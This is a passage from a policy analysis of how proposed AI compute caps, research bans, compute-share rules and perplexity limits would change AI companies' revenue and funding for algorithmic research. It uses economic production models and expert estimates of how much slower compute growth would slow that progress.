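3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of the error and a description of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category.
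4. An independent auditor checks the report.

In their example of a company without limits, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers, and another 2% to customer requests that the company later trains on. In the example with limits, capabilities research takes 20% and customers 51%. They want companies to face real liability for false reports, for instance by including the figures in their financial disclosures. They think extra checks could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would exceed the stricter rule's entire 5% allowance.

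The AI Futures Project also suggests barring companies from using AI models less than nine months old for AI research. Human researchers would then be worth more than they are now, because their AI assistants would be weaker. The project's preferred rule, a limit on the risk each company may create, could make efficiency less attractive. Companies would have reason to agree on algorithms that were ten times less efficient if those algorithms were safer.

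One commenter on Plan A proposed restricting the world's supply of chips and letting algorithmic research continue, expecting scarce compute to slow that research substantially. The commenter guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years but gave no calculation.

### Why cheaper inference would still pay

A better training method earns a company money mainly by putting it ahead of competitors, so publishing the method removes most of the reward. But a cheaper inference method lowers a company's own costs even if everyone else knows the method. In the OpenAI example, halving the cost of serving customers would save $4 billion a year. Competition would eventually pass much of that saving on to customers through lower prices, but a company that didn't adopt the method would lose money in the meantime.

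Even a total pause on frontier training would leave work on cheaper inference profitable. The AI Futures Project lists continued human work of this kind among the main weaknesses of the pause it proposes. A company could probably test some of that work on live customer traffic, using chips that the proposal requires it to devote to customers.

Because the share rule counts compute rather than answers, serving customers more efficiently can shrink a company's research allowance. If OpenAI halved its serving cost and kept its prices, customers would use $4 billion of compute. To keep their share at 70%, the company would have to cut its total compute to $5.7 billion, which would also halve its research allowance. If it passed the saving on, demand would roughly double, assuming the same price response as before, and the allowance would stay about the same. The rule therefore gives companies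 a reason to cut prices, which spreads AI more widely but leaves them with little extra money for research.

Software that keeps chips busier, such as the techniques Chinese laboratories used to get more out of weaker hardware, wouldn't weaken a training cap. The cap counts arithmetic operations, and this software doesn't reduce the number needed for each answer. A model design that needs fewer operations per answer would weaken the cap. If half of a training run's operations go to writing answers, halving the operations per answer cuts the run's total by a quarter, and a government would have to lower the cap by a quarter to keep it equally strict.

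MIRI's research ban would have to draw a similar line. The ban is meant to stop research that makes general AI more capable, and research that makes models cheaper to serve can do that. A model that can think ten times as long for the same price will often give better answers, and MIRI's draft describes methods that make much better use of inference as a major risk.

### Limiting ability instead of compute

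In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting what models can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes measuring models by perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, broadened this into a call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, to be loosened as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

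If governments limited perplexity instead of compute, they would not need to lower the cap every time methods improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a personal comment making this case from a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The researcher argues that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Inspectors would still need to consider efficiency, because better methods would let a secret project exceed the limit with fewer chips.

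For a company already at a true limit on ability, better training methods could make the permitted product cheaper to train but not better. OpenAI's final training runs cost perhaps $0.9 billion in 2025, so a tenfold gain in training efficiency would save about $0.8 billion, or 9% of what it spent on research compute. Halving the cost of inference would save five times as much. Companies below the limit would still gain from training efficiency because it would help them catch up, and a newcomer might have more reason to fund it than the leader.

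Perplexity covers only pre-training, so it misses ability gained through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from graded results. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic as its chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he welcomes the idea of shared measures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's view that under a limit based on perplexity, laboratories would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and could use the delay to find better ways to train models. That search for better training methods is the scarcity effect, and Anthropic, a leading laboratory, is predicting it for the industry. Anthropic has an interest in the argument, however, since it has said it prefers limits based on tests of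 ability.

OpenAI's own history supports the prediction. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training score, but o3 did much better on an index of ability, at 149 against 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4 almost three years earlier. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, near the end of that period. A limit at GPT-4's score would therefore probably have cost the company little, and the research money would have gone where most of the progress happened anyway. (He mentions a concern that the flat stretch might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts it.)

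A limit on perplexity would also make it worthwhile to manipulate the score. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's, so they look better on a score that averages over pieces. If two models find a text equally hard to predict, and one splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,250, the second gets a score 20% lower. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could stay within the limit by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit would be better than nothing, though weaker than other ways of slowing development.

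### What each design would reward

The entries for revenue assume that every major country takes part, so that no company can escape by moving.

| Design | Expected revenue | Reward for training efficiency | Reward for inference efficiency | Who else might pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on each training run | Grows, but more slowly | High, as the main legal route to a better model | High | Universities, volunteers, states |
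| Cap plus a ban on research | Sales of existing models and narrow AI | Almost none for companies that obey | High if regulators permit the work | States, in secret |
| Publication of nearly all research | Grows with training compute | Low for methods, higher for data | Moderate, since rivals can copy it | Governments, universities |
| 70% of compute for customers, 25% for safety | Close to what it would have been at first | High for each experiment, but few experiments | High if companies can find more customers | Charities that receive compute |
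| Limit on perplexity | Little changed while reinforcement learning keeps working | Low for pre-training, high for reinforcement learning | High | States that want stronger AI |
| Limit on all abilities | 24% to 43% below expectations in the first year, if the frontier freezes | Mostly savings on training bills | High | Newcomers' investors, states |

A strict cap would make non-commercial money more important, because the largest legal training run would become cheap. About 80 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. Those chips would cost around $2.5 million at the price implied by MIRI's draft, which a university or charity could afford. Such groups don't need revenue from AI, so a fall in that revenue wouldn't cut their funding, and they would test methods at the same scale as the richest companies. The volunteers who developed Muon in an online contest did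 useful work with far less compute. But these groups couldn't easily replace the thousands of researchers whom companies now employ, or pay for large numbers of experiments.

Safety rules could also create a source of funding that doesn't depend on profit. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet the 25% requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations. In the OpenAI example, that would be up to $4.3 billion of compute a year for work whose results everyone could read. Some of that work would help companies train better models, and the AI Futures Project would require auditors to make sure any such gains became public.

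### Research in hope of the end

A company may keep paying for methods it can't use yet if it expects the cap to end. Suppose a method would be worth $1 billion in giant training runs, the company discounts future income by 15% a year, and there is a 30% chance each year that a rival finds the method too. If the cap will end in 18 months, the method is worth about $475 million today. If it will end in ten years, the method is worth about $7 million, though chips would be more plentiful by then, which would raise the value somewhat.

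The proposals differ in how long they would last. Larsen and colleagues analyse a perplexity limit that holds for at least a few months. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year before China caught up, while an international agreement could last for years or even decades. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, and governments would probably not lift it until researchers had succeeded in controlling AI for years. Investors might doubt that an agreement would last for decades, though. MIRI's researchers accept that their treaty could fail, and every sign of trouble between the two main powers would make a secret store of better methods more valuable.

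Companies could also prepare in ways other than algorithmic research. The AI Futures Project worries that during a pause they would generate training data for later use. It also worries about a buildup of chips. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if a deal collapsed after a few years, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when it began, and AI would advance faster than it would have without one.

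Under Plan A, data centres built after the deal would be destroyed if it broke down. This would weaken the incentive to develop methods for giant training runs, since the chips needed for those runs would be gone. A training cap without this provision would let companies buy chips for inference, which they could switch to training soon after the cap ended. Whether research on methods for large runs was profitable would then depend on how soon that happened.

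Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Until then, a better training method would earn nothing above the limit, so a laboratory with many good ideas waiting would have a strong reason to fund safety research. But if the limit moved for everyone at once, rivals would also benefit from the research that laboratory had paid for, just as they do when a laboratory publishes an algorithm.

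## Models and expert estimates of how funding changes algorithmic progress

Companies improve algorithms by spending research money on labour, which now includes AI agents as well as people, and on experiment compute, the chips on which they test ideas. Economists combine the two into one quantity, research effort, using formulas they first applied to factories. How much a change in funding affects algorithmic progress depends on which formula is right and on how quickly good ideas run out.

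### Turning money into research effort

Let L be research labour and E be experiment compute, each measured against its level before the cap, so that both start at 1. The simplest formula, called Cobb-Douglas after its two inventors, is

F = L^α · E^(1−α),

where F is research effort and α is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. With equal weights (α = 0.5), effort is the square root of L times E. Doubling the researchers then raises effort by 41%, and cutting experiment compute fivefold divides it by 2.2. Extra people can always make up for lost chips, but here the company would need five times as many.

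That may be too optimistic, because a researcher with no chips to run an experiment on can only think. The CES formula (for constant elasticity of substitution) adds a number, σ, for how well one input can replace the other:

F = [α·L^r + (1−α)·E^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. As σ falls towards 0, the scarcer input alone limits research, and above 1 the two inputs easily substitute for each other. With equal weights on the inputs, cutting experiment compute fivefold leaves the following share of the original research effort.

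| σ | Labour halves | Labour unchanged | Labour rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 33% | 35% |
| 1 | 32% | 45% | 55% |
| 2.58 | 34% | 54% | 73% |

If σ is low, hiring or firing researchers has little effect on algorithmic progress at a laboratory short of chips. Funding for researchers makes a big difference only in the lower rows of the table.

Effort then has to become progress. Most of the models use a rule from the economist Charles Jones, in which the yearly growth rate of algorithm quality, A, is

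θ · F^λ / A^β.

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because teams working in parallel often try the same thing. The exponent β makes each gain harder to find than the last. In the long run, the logarithmic growth rate of A is λ/β times that of effort, so effort must keep growing to sustain a steady rate of progress. A laboratory that froze its staff and chips would still improve its methods, but by a smaller percentage each year.

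### Whether researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which describes how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to pay. Laboratories that could easily replace researchers with chips would have shifted heavily toward chips, while others would have kept a similar mix. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to chip prices in 27 company-years and estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that replacement is easy.

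Whitfill and Wu's answer reversed when they counted near-frontier experiments, instead of raw compute, as an input. Ideas that work in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers need tests close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such test became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

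Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which version is right. They had no figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much for experiments as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. A constant error would do no harm, but Whitfill and Wu accept that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), an earlier growth model, assumed a σ of 1 and noted that if scientists were harder to replace than that, the best plan might be to spend more on scientists.

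In the version with near-frontier experiments, the number of experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the size of its largest model. If a cap on each training run makes that model ten times smaller and leaves research compute unchanged, the company can run ten times as many experiments at the full legal size. The bottleneck then shifts from chips to researchers. So in this version, where hiring does least for a company today, funding for researchers would matter most under such a cap, at least for methods that work at the legal scale.

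### What experts expect from less compute

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a discussion of export controls that a fivefold cut in compute would roughly halve the rate of algorithmic progress if the number and quality of researchers stayed the same. He used a Cobb-Douglas production function with a weight of 0.5 on compute, which gives a slowdown of 5^0.5, or about 2.2×. Survey numbers behind the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* imply a weight of 0.43, which gives a slowdown of 2.0×.

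If AI did all the research, he expects the slowdown would be about 3.5×, because the same chips would run both the experiments and the researchers. Fewer chips would mean fewer AI researchers working in parallel, each as fast as before. Ten workers in parallel achieve less than one worker who is ten times as fast, so he halves the weight on labour to 0.25. The weights on labour and experiments then add up to 0.75, and 5^0.75 is about 3.3. He rounds up because he expects experiments to matter more once research is automatic.

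The penalty for parallel work also affects how much money could help. If the penalty applies to people, doubling the headcount raises effort by only 19%, and making up for a fivefold cut in compute would take 25 times as many researchers. In that case, a company would do better to make its existing researchers faster, for instance by giving them AI agents.

Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated the effect of holding compute constant rather than reducing it. He used the group's forecasting model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, to predict when an AI could take over a laboratory's programming. By default, this "automated coder" arrives in 2030. If experiment and training compute both stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, which makes the wait from that date about four times as long. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, and the wait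 is less than twice as long, at 2.2 years instead of 1.2.

He then rebuilt the result with simpler arithmetic.

1. Experiment compute grows about 3× a year now and research labour about 2×. The project expects these rates to slow to 2× and 1.5× by 2030.
2. Ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5×. A hundred times as much labour raises it about 3×.
3. Compute growth therefore adds 1.3× to 1.55× to effort each year, and labour growth adds 1.1× to 1.2×. Compute accounts for about 70% of the growth.
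4. If compute stops growing, effort grows at about 30% of its former pace (in logarithms). Progress slows only gradually, because nothing is missing on the first day.
5. Averaged over about 12 years, algorithmic progress runs at roughly half speed. Training compute, the other source of better models, has also stopped growing, so overall progress runs at about a quarter.

The date matters so much because of the fourth step. A laboratory that is a year from its goal when growth stops can get most of the way there on the chips it already has. Lifland left AI labour out of his calculation. He expected it to reduce the slowdown at first, since more of the gains would come from labour, but in the full model coding labour alone cannot raise research effort more than 15-fold.

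A third estimate concerns the length of tasks that AI can do, which METR measures as the time a person would need for the longest software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that its growth is proportional to the growth of compute. Task length depends on effective compute, and in their main model algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. If compute for research and training grew half as fast, task length would also grow half as fast.

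One test of a link in the argument compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Within each family, task length grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute gave tasks about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, which slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, models become able to do one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For models that have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. If returns to compute are diminishing, as the levelling-off suggests they may be, the delays are longer still.

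### Where revenue would enter these models

None of these calculations lets headcount or pay respond to lost revenue. Greenblatt holds the researchers fixed, and Lifland assumes that labour grows independently of revenue. Whitfill and Wu let a company choose its mix of staff and chips, but they take its total research effort as given and wages from the data. The main model in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast does not include labour.

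That forecast does come closest. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff and remark that compute and labour might plausibly slow together, because the same investment pays for both. In that case, their simple rule still holds. If only compute slows, halving its growth cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. (They assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year and that labour has a weight of 0.67 in algorithmic research.)

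On these numbers, staff growth accounts for about a tenth of the growth in task length. The slowdown would be about 55% if lost revenue stopped hiring altogether, and 35% if scarcity doubled the growth rate of staff, to about 2.6× a year. These two cases differ by 20 points, while the slowdown in compute accounts for 45 points.

Adding a response to Lifland's arithmetic gives a similar result. Before the halt, compute and labour together raised effort about 1.6× a year. Labour alone would have to grow about sevenfold a year to match that. Companies could not hire people that fast, but they can add agents that fast, as OpenAI did this year.

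### Innovations that needed few chips

Lifland and Whitfill et al. infer the importance of compute from trends or from interviews and surveys. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* instead lists 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the experiments in each original paper took. The Transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips of the day. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible amount, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model.

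Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a limit on researchers' compute. About half needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half also needed no more computing capacity than eight H100 chips. He therefore doesn't expect caps alone to slow progress dramatically.

The catalogue probably understates the compute that research takes. Barnett counted only what the papers reported, which leaves out failed experiments, early exploration, and many of the later tests that showed whether a method worked at scale. He also excluded reinforcement learning and had no access to the closed laboratories, where the largest experiments happen. However, researchers may have used more compute than they needed, because they had it.

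Compute use per innovation is also rising by about 2.5× a year. On that trend, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level could then hurt algorithmic progress. Counting innovations also treats a small memory-saving trick as equal to the Transformer.

Barnett cautions that his data come from years when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute, so they may not reflect the scarcity effect. He expects that under a strict limit researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, and he thinks they might shift towards inventions that need less compute to develop and suit smaller models. That shift would change the direction of research but not its funding.

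The gains from such a shift depend on whether good ideas work at small scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides algorithms into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly in large training runs. In tests on small models of two sizes, several methods of the first kind together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Methods of the second kind made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect as size increased.

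Some of the biggest gains are in the second group. Sanderson and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 20- to 50-fold saving and mixture-of-experts models with about a 7-fold saving. They place the largest benefits of mixtures of experts in runs above about 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's proposed limit, the strictest published cap, is ten times higher, so these methods would still be useful when it took effect. A cap that fell every year would eventually remove that advantage, and companies would lose some of their earlier algorithmic gains as well as compute with each cut.

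Companies would probably put the freed chips to other uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a small example from August, when the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. That was a rule inside one company, but a cap on each training run would also let companies reassign chips.

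### When agents supply the labour

All of these estimates treat people as the main source of research labour, at least until research is automated. That is already out of date at OpenAI, where the median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, about four times the mid-August figure, according to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports the same pace in the company's data.

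The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives more of the November figures. For each researcher, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, 11 times as much as before. They finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, which may explain part of the rise. Researchers still complained about agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

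AI agents change both predictions about funding, because a company can spend extra money on them and get more work without hiring anyone. The same money spent on a few hundred sought-after researchers would mostly raise their pay.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much they valued agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means a company that switched off its agents would lose as much labour as one that dismissed 40% of its researchers. If each researcher costs $1 million a year and uses $600,000 of agents, dropping the agents saves $600,000 per researcher. Dismissing 40% of the researchers, along with the agents they use, saves $640,000 per researcher originally employed.

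Cutting agents and cutting staff look equally good at list prices, but agents cost the company less than that, so they are better value than staff. Cutting agents frees chip time, which a laboratory with unserved customers can sell. If demand has collapsed and the chip contracts still run, the agents cost little more than electricity, so cutting them saves little and the company would do better to cut staff. Agents are therefore the easiest thing to cut in a mild downturn, but staff may be easier to cut in a severe one.

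A pilot trial gives some idea of how much a cap would slow researchers by holding back newer AI assistants. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, a small example of efficiency research, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. The Rundown AI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have lately been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined tasks, probably mainly because of AI assistance.

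Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI agents, which then improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu write research labour as H + A·K/c, where H is human labour, A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the compute for running agents and c is the compute one agent needs. If A triples and K stays the same, the number of agents triples.

If agents can replace experiments and the ratio λ/β is above 1, progress speeds up without limit on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, but the data are too sparse to distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. If the ratio is above 1, a cap would have to fall ever faster even if AI companies' income stopped growing. If experiments and labour are complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a shortage of experiment compute would stop the speed-up well before that point.

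### How far the cap would have to fall

Suppose that algorithms improve 3× a year, that labour and experiment compute count equally toward research effort, and, as a simplification, that yearly progress falls in proportion to that effort. Suppose also that governments cut experiment compute fivefold, which a limit on all research compute could do but a cap on each run would not.

1. If funding for labour halves, research effort falls to the square root of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.32 of its old level.
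2. Progress becomes 3^0.32, or about 1.4× a year.
3. Over five years, that adds up to a factor of about 6, so the cap has to fall about 6-fold.

If funding for labour rises by half instead, effort falls to 0.55, progress is about 1.8× a year and the cap has to fall 20-fold. If progress did not slow, the cap would have to fall 243-fold. The published weights on labour range from about a third to two thirds, and the result depends on which weight is used.

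| Weight of labour | Labour halves | Labour unchanged | Labour rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4-fold | 7-fold | 9-fold |
| One half | 6-fold | 12-fold | 20-fold |
| Two thirds | 8-fold | 25-fold | 67-fold |

In every case, the cut in compute slows algorithmic progress more than any plausible rise in labour speeds it up. Restoring the old rate would take 2.2 times as much labour if labour's weight is two thirds, 5 times as much if it is one half, and 25 times as much if it is one third.

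If a cap limits each training run but leaves experiment compute alone, algorithmic progress speeds up or slows down depending on how funding changes. With labour and experiment compute weighted equally, the cap has to fall 49-fold in five years if labour is halved, and 835-fold if labour rises by half. A cap starting at 10^25 FLOP would end at about 2×10^23 FLOP with halved labour and 1.2×10^22 FLOP with increased labour.

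### A bigger share against slower growth

The simple rule leaves out β, the exponent for how much harder ideas become to find. When β is included, a one-time change in funding matters less over time, and the growth rate of funding matters more. This affects the two predictions differently. The scarcity effect raises the share of a company's budget that goes to efficiency research, which can't keep rising because it can't exceed 100%. The revenue effect slows the budget's growth every year.

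Without a cap, research budgets grow 2.5× a year, in line with revenue. Cheaper chips and other savings raise the amount of research each dollar buys by about 1.27× a year, so research effort grows 3.2× and algorithms improve 3×. If a cap freezes the frontier and better models accounted for 61% of revenue growth, budgets grow only 1.43× a year. The calculation uses figures from company accounts, a λ of 1 and the ratio of 0.95, and it assumes that the share of money going to efficiency research jumps on the day the cap begins.

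| Case | Gain in efficiency after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in funding | 3× | 9× | 243× |
| Slower revenue growth, same share | 2.5× | 5× | 31× |
| Slower growth, share up 28% | 2.9× | 6× | 39× |
| Slower growth, share up 2.3 times | 4.3× | 10× | 68× |

Both increases in the share are based on Popp's energy elasticity, one for a doubling in the value of saving compute and the other for a tenfold rise. With the larger increase, progress runs ahead of the uncapped path for two years and falls behind it in the third. A government that judged the cap by its first two years would conclude that the incentive to save compute had outweighed any loss of funding. If only 30% of revenue growth came from better models, the ratchet would slow much less, to 85-fold over five years with an unchanged share.

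These results assume that research budgets change in proportion to revenue, an elasticity of 1. The drug studies found elasticities both above and below 1, and a company with Anthropic's savings could keep up its research spending for several years despite weaker revenue. Revenue growth would also slow further as customers finished adopting the models on sale, which would weaken research more than the table shows.

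Cheaper agents could let research effort grow without revenue growth. Suppose agents did all the research labour, a company's budget stopped growing and the price of agents fell ninefold a year, the slowest fall in Epoch AI's range for AI prices. With labour and experiments weighted equally, that fall and the same 1.27× gain on experiments would still raise research effort 3.4× a year, slightly more than the 3.2× that threefold progress needs. Part of the price fall comes from algorithmic progress and from distilling stronger models, so it would probably slow under a cap. But even a fourfold fall would raise effort about 2.3× a year with no new money from customers or investors.
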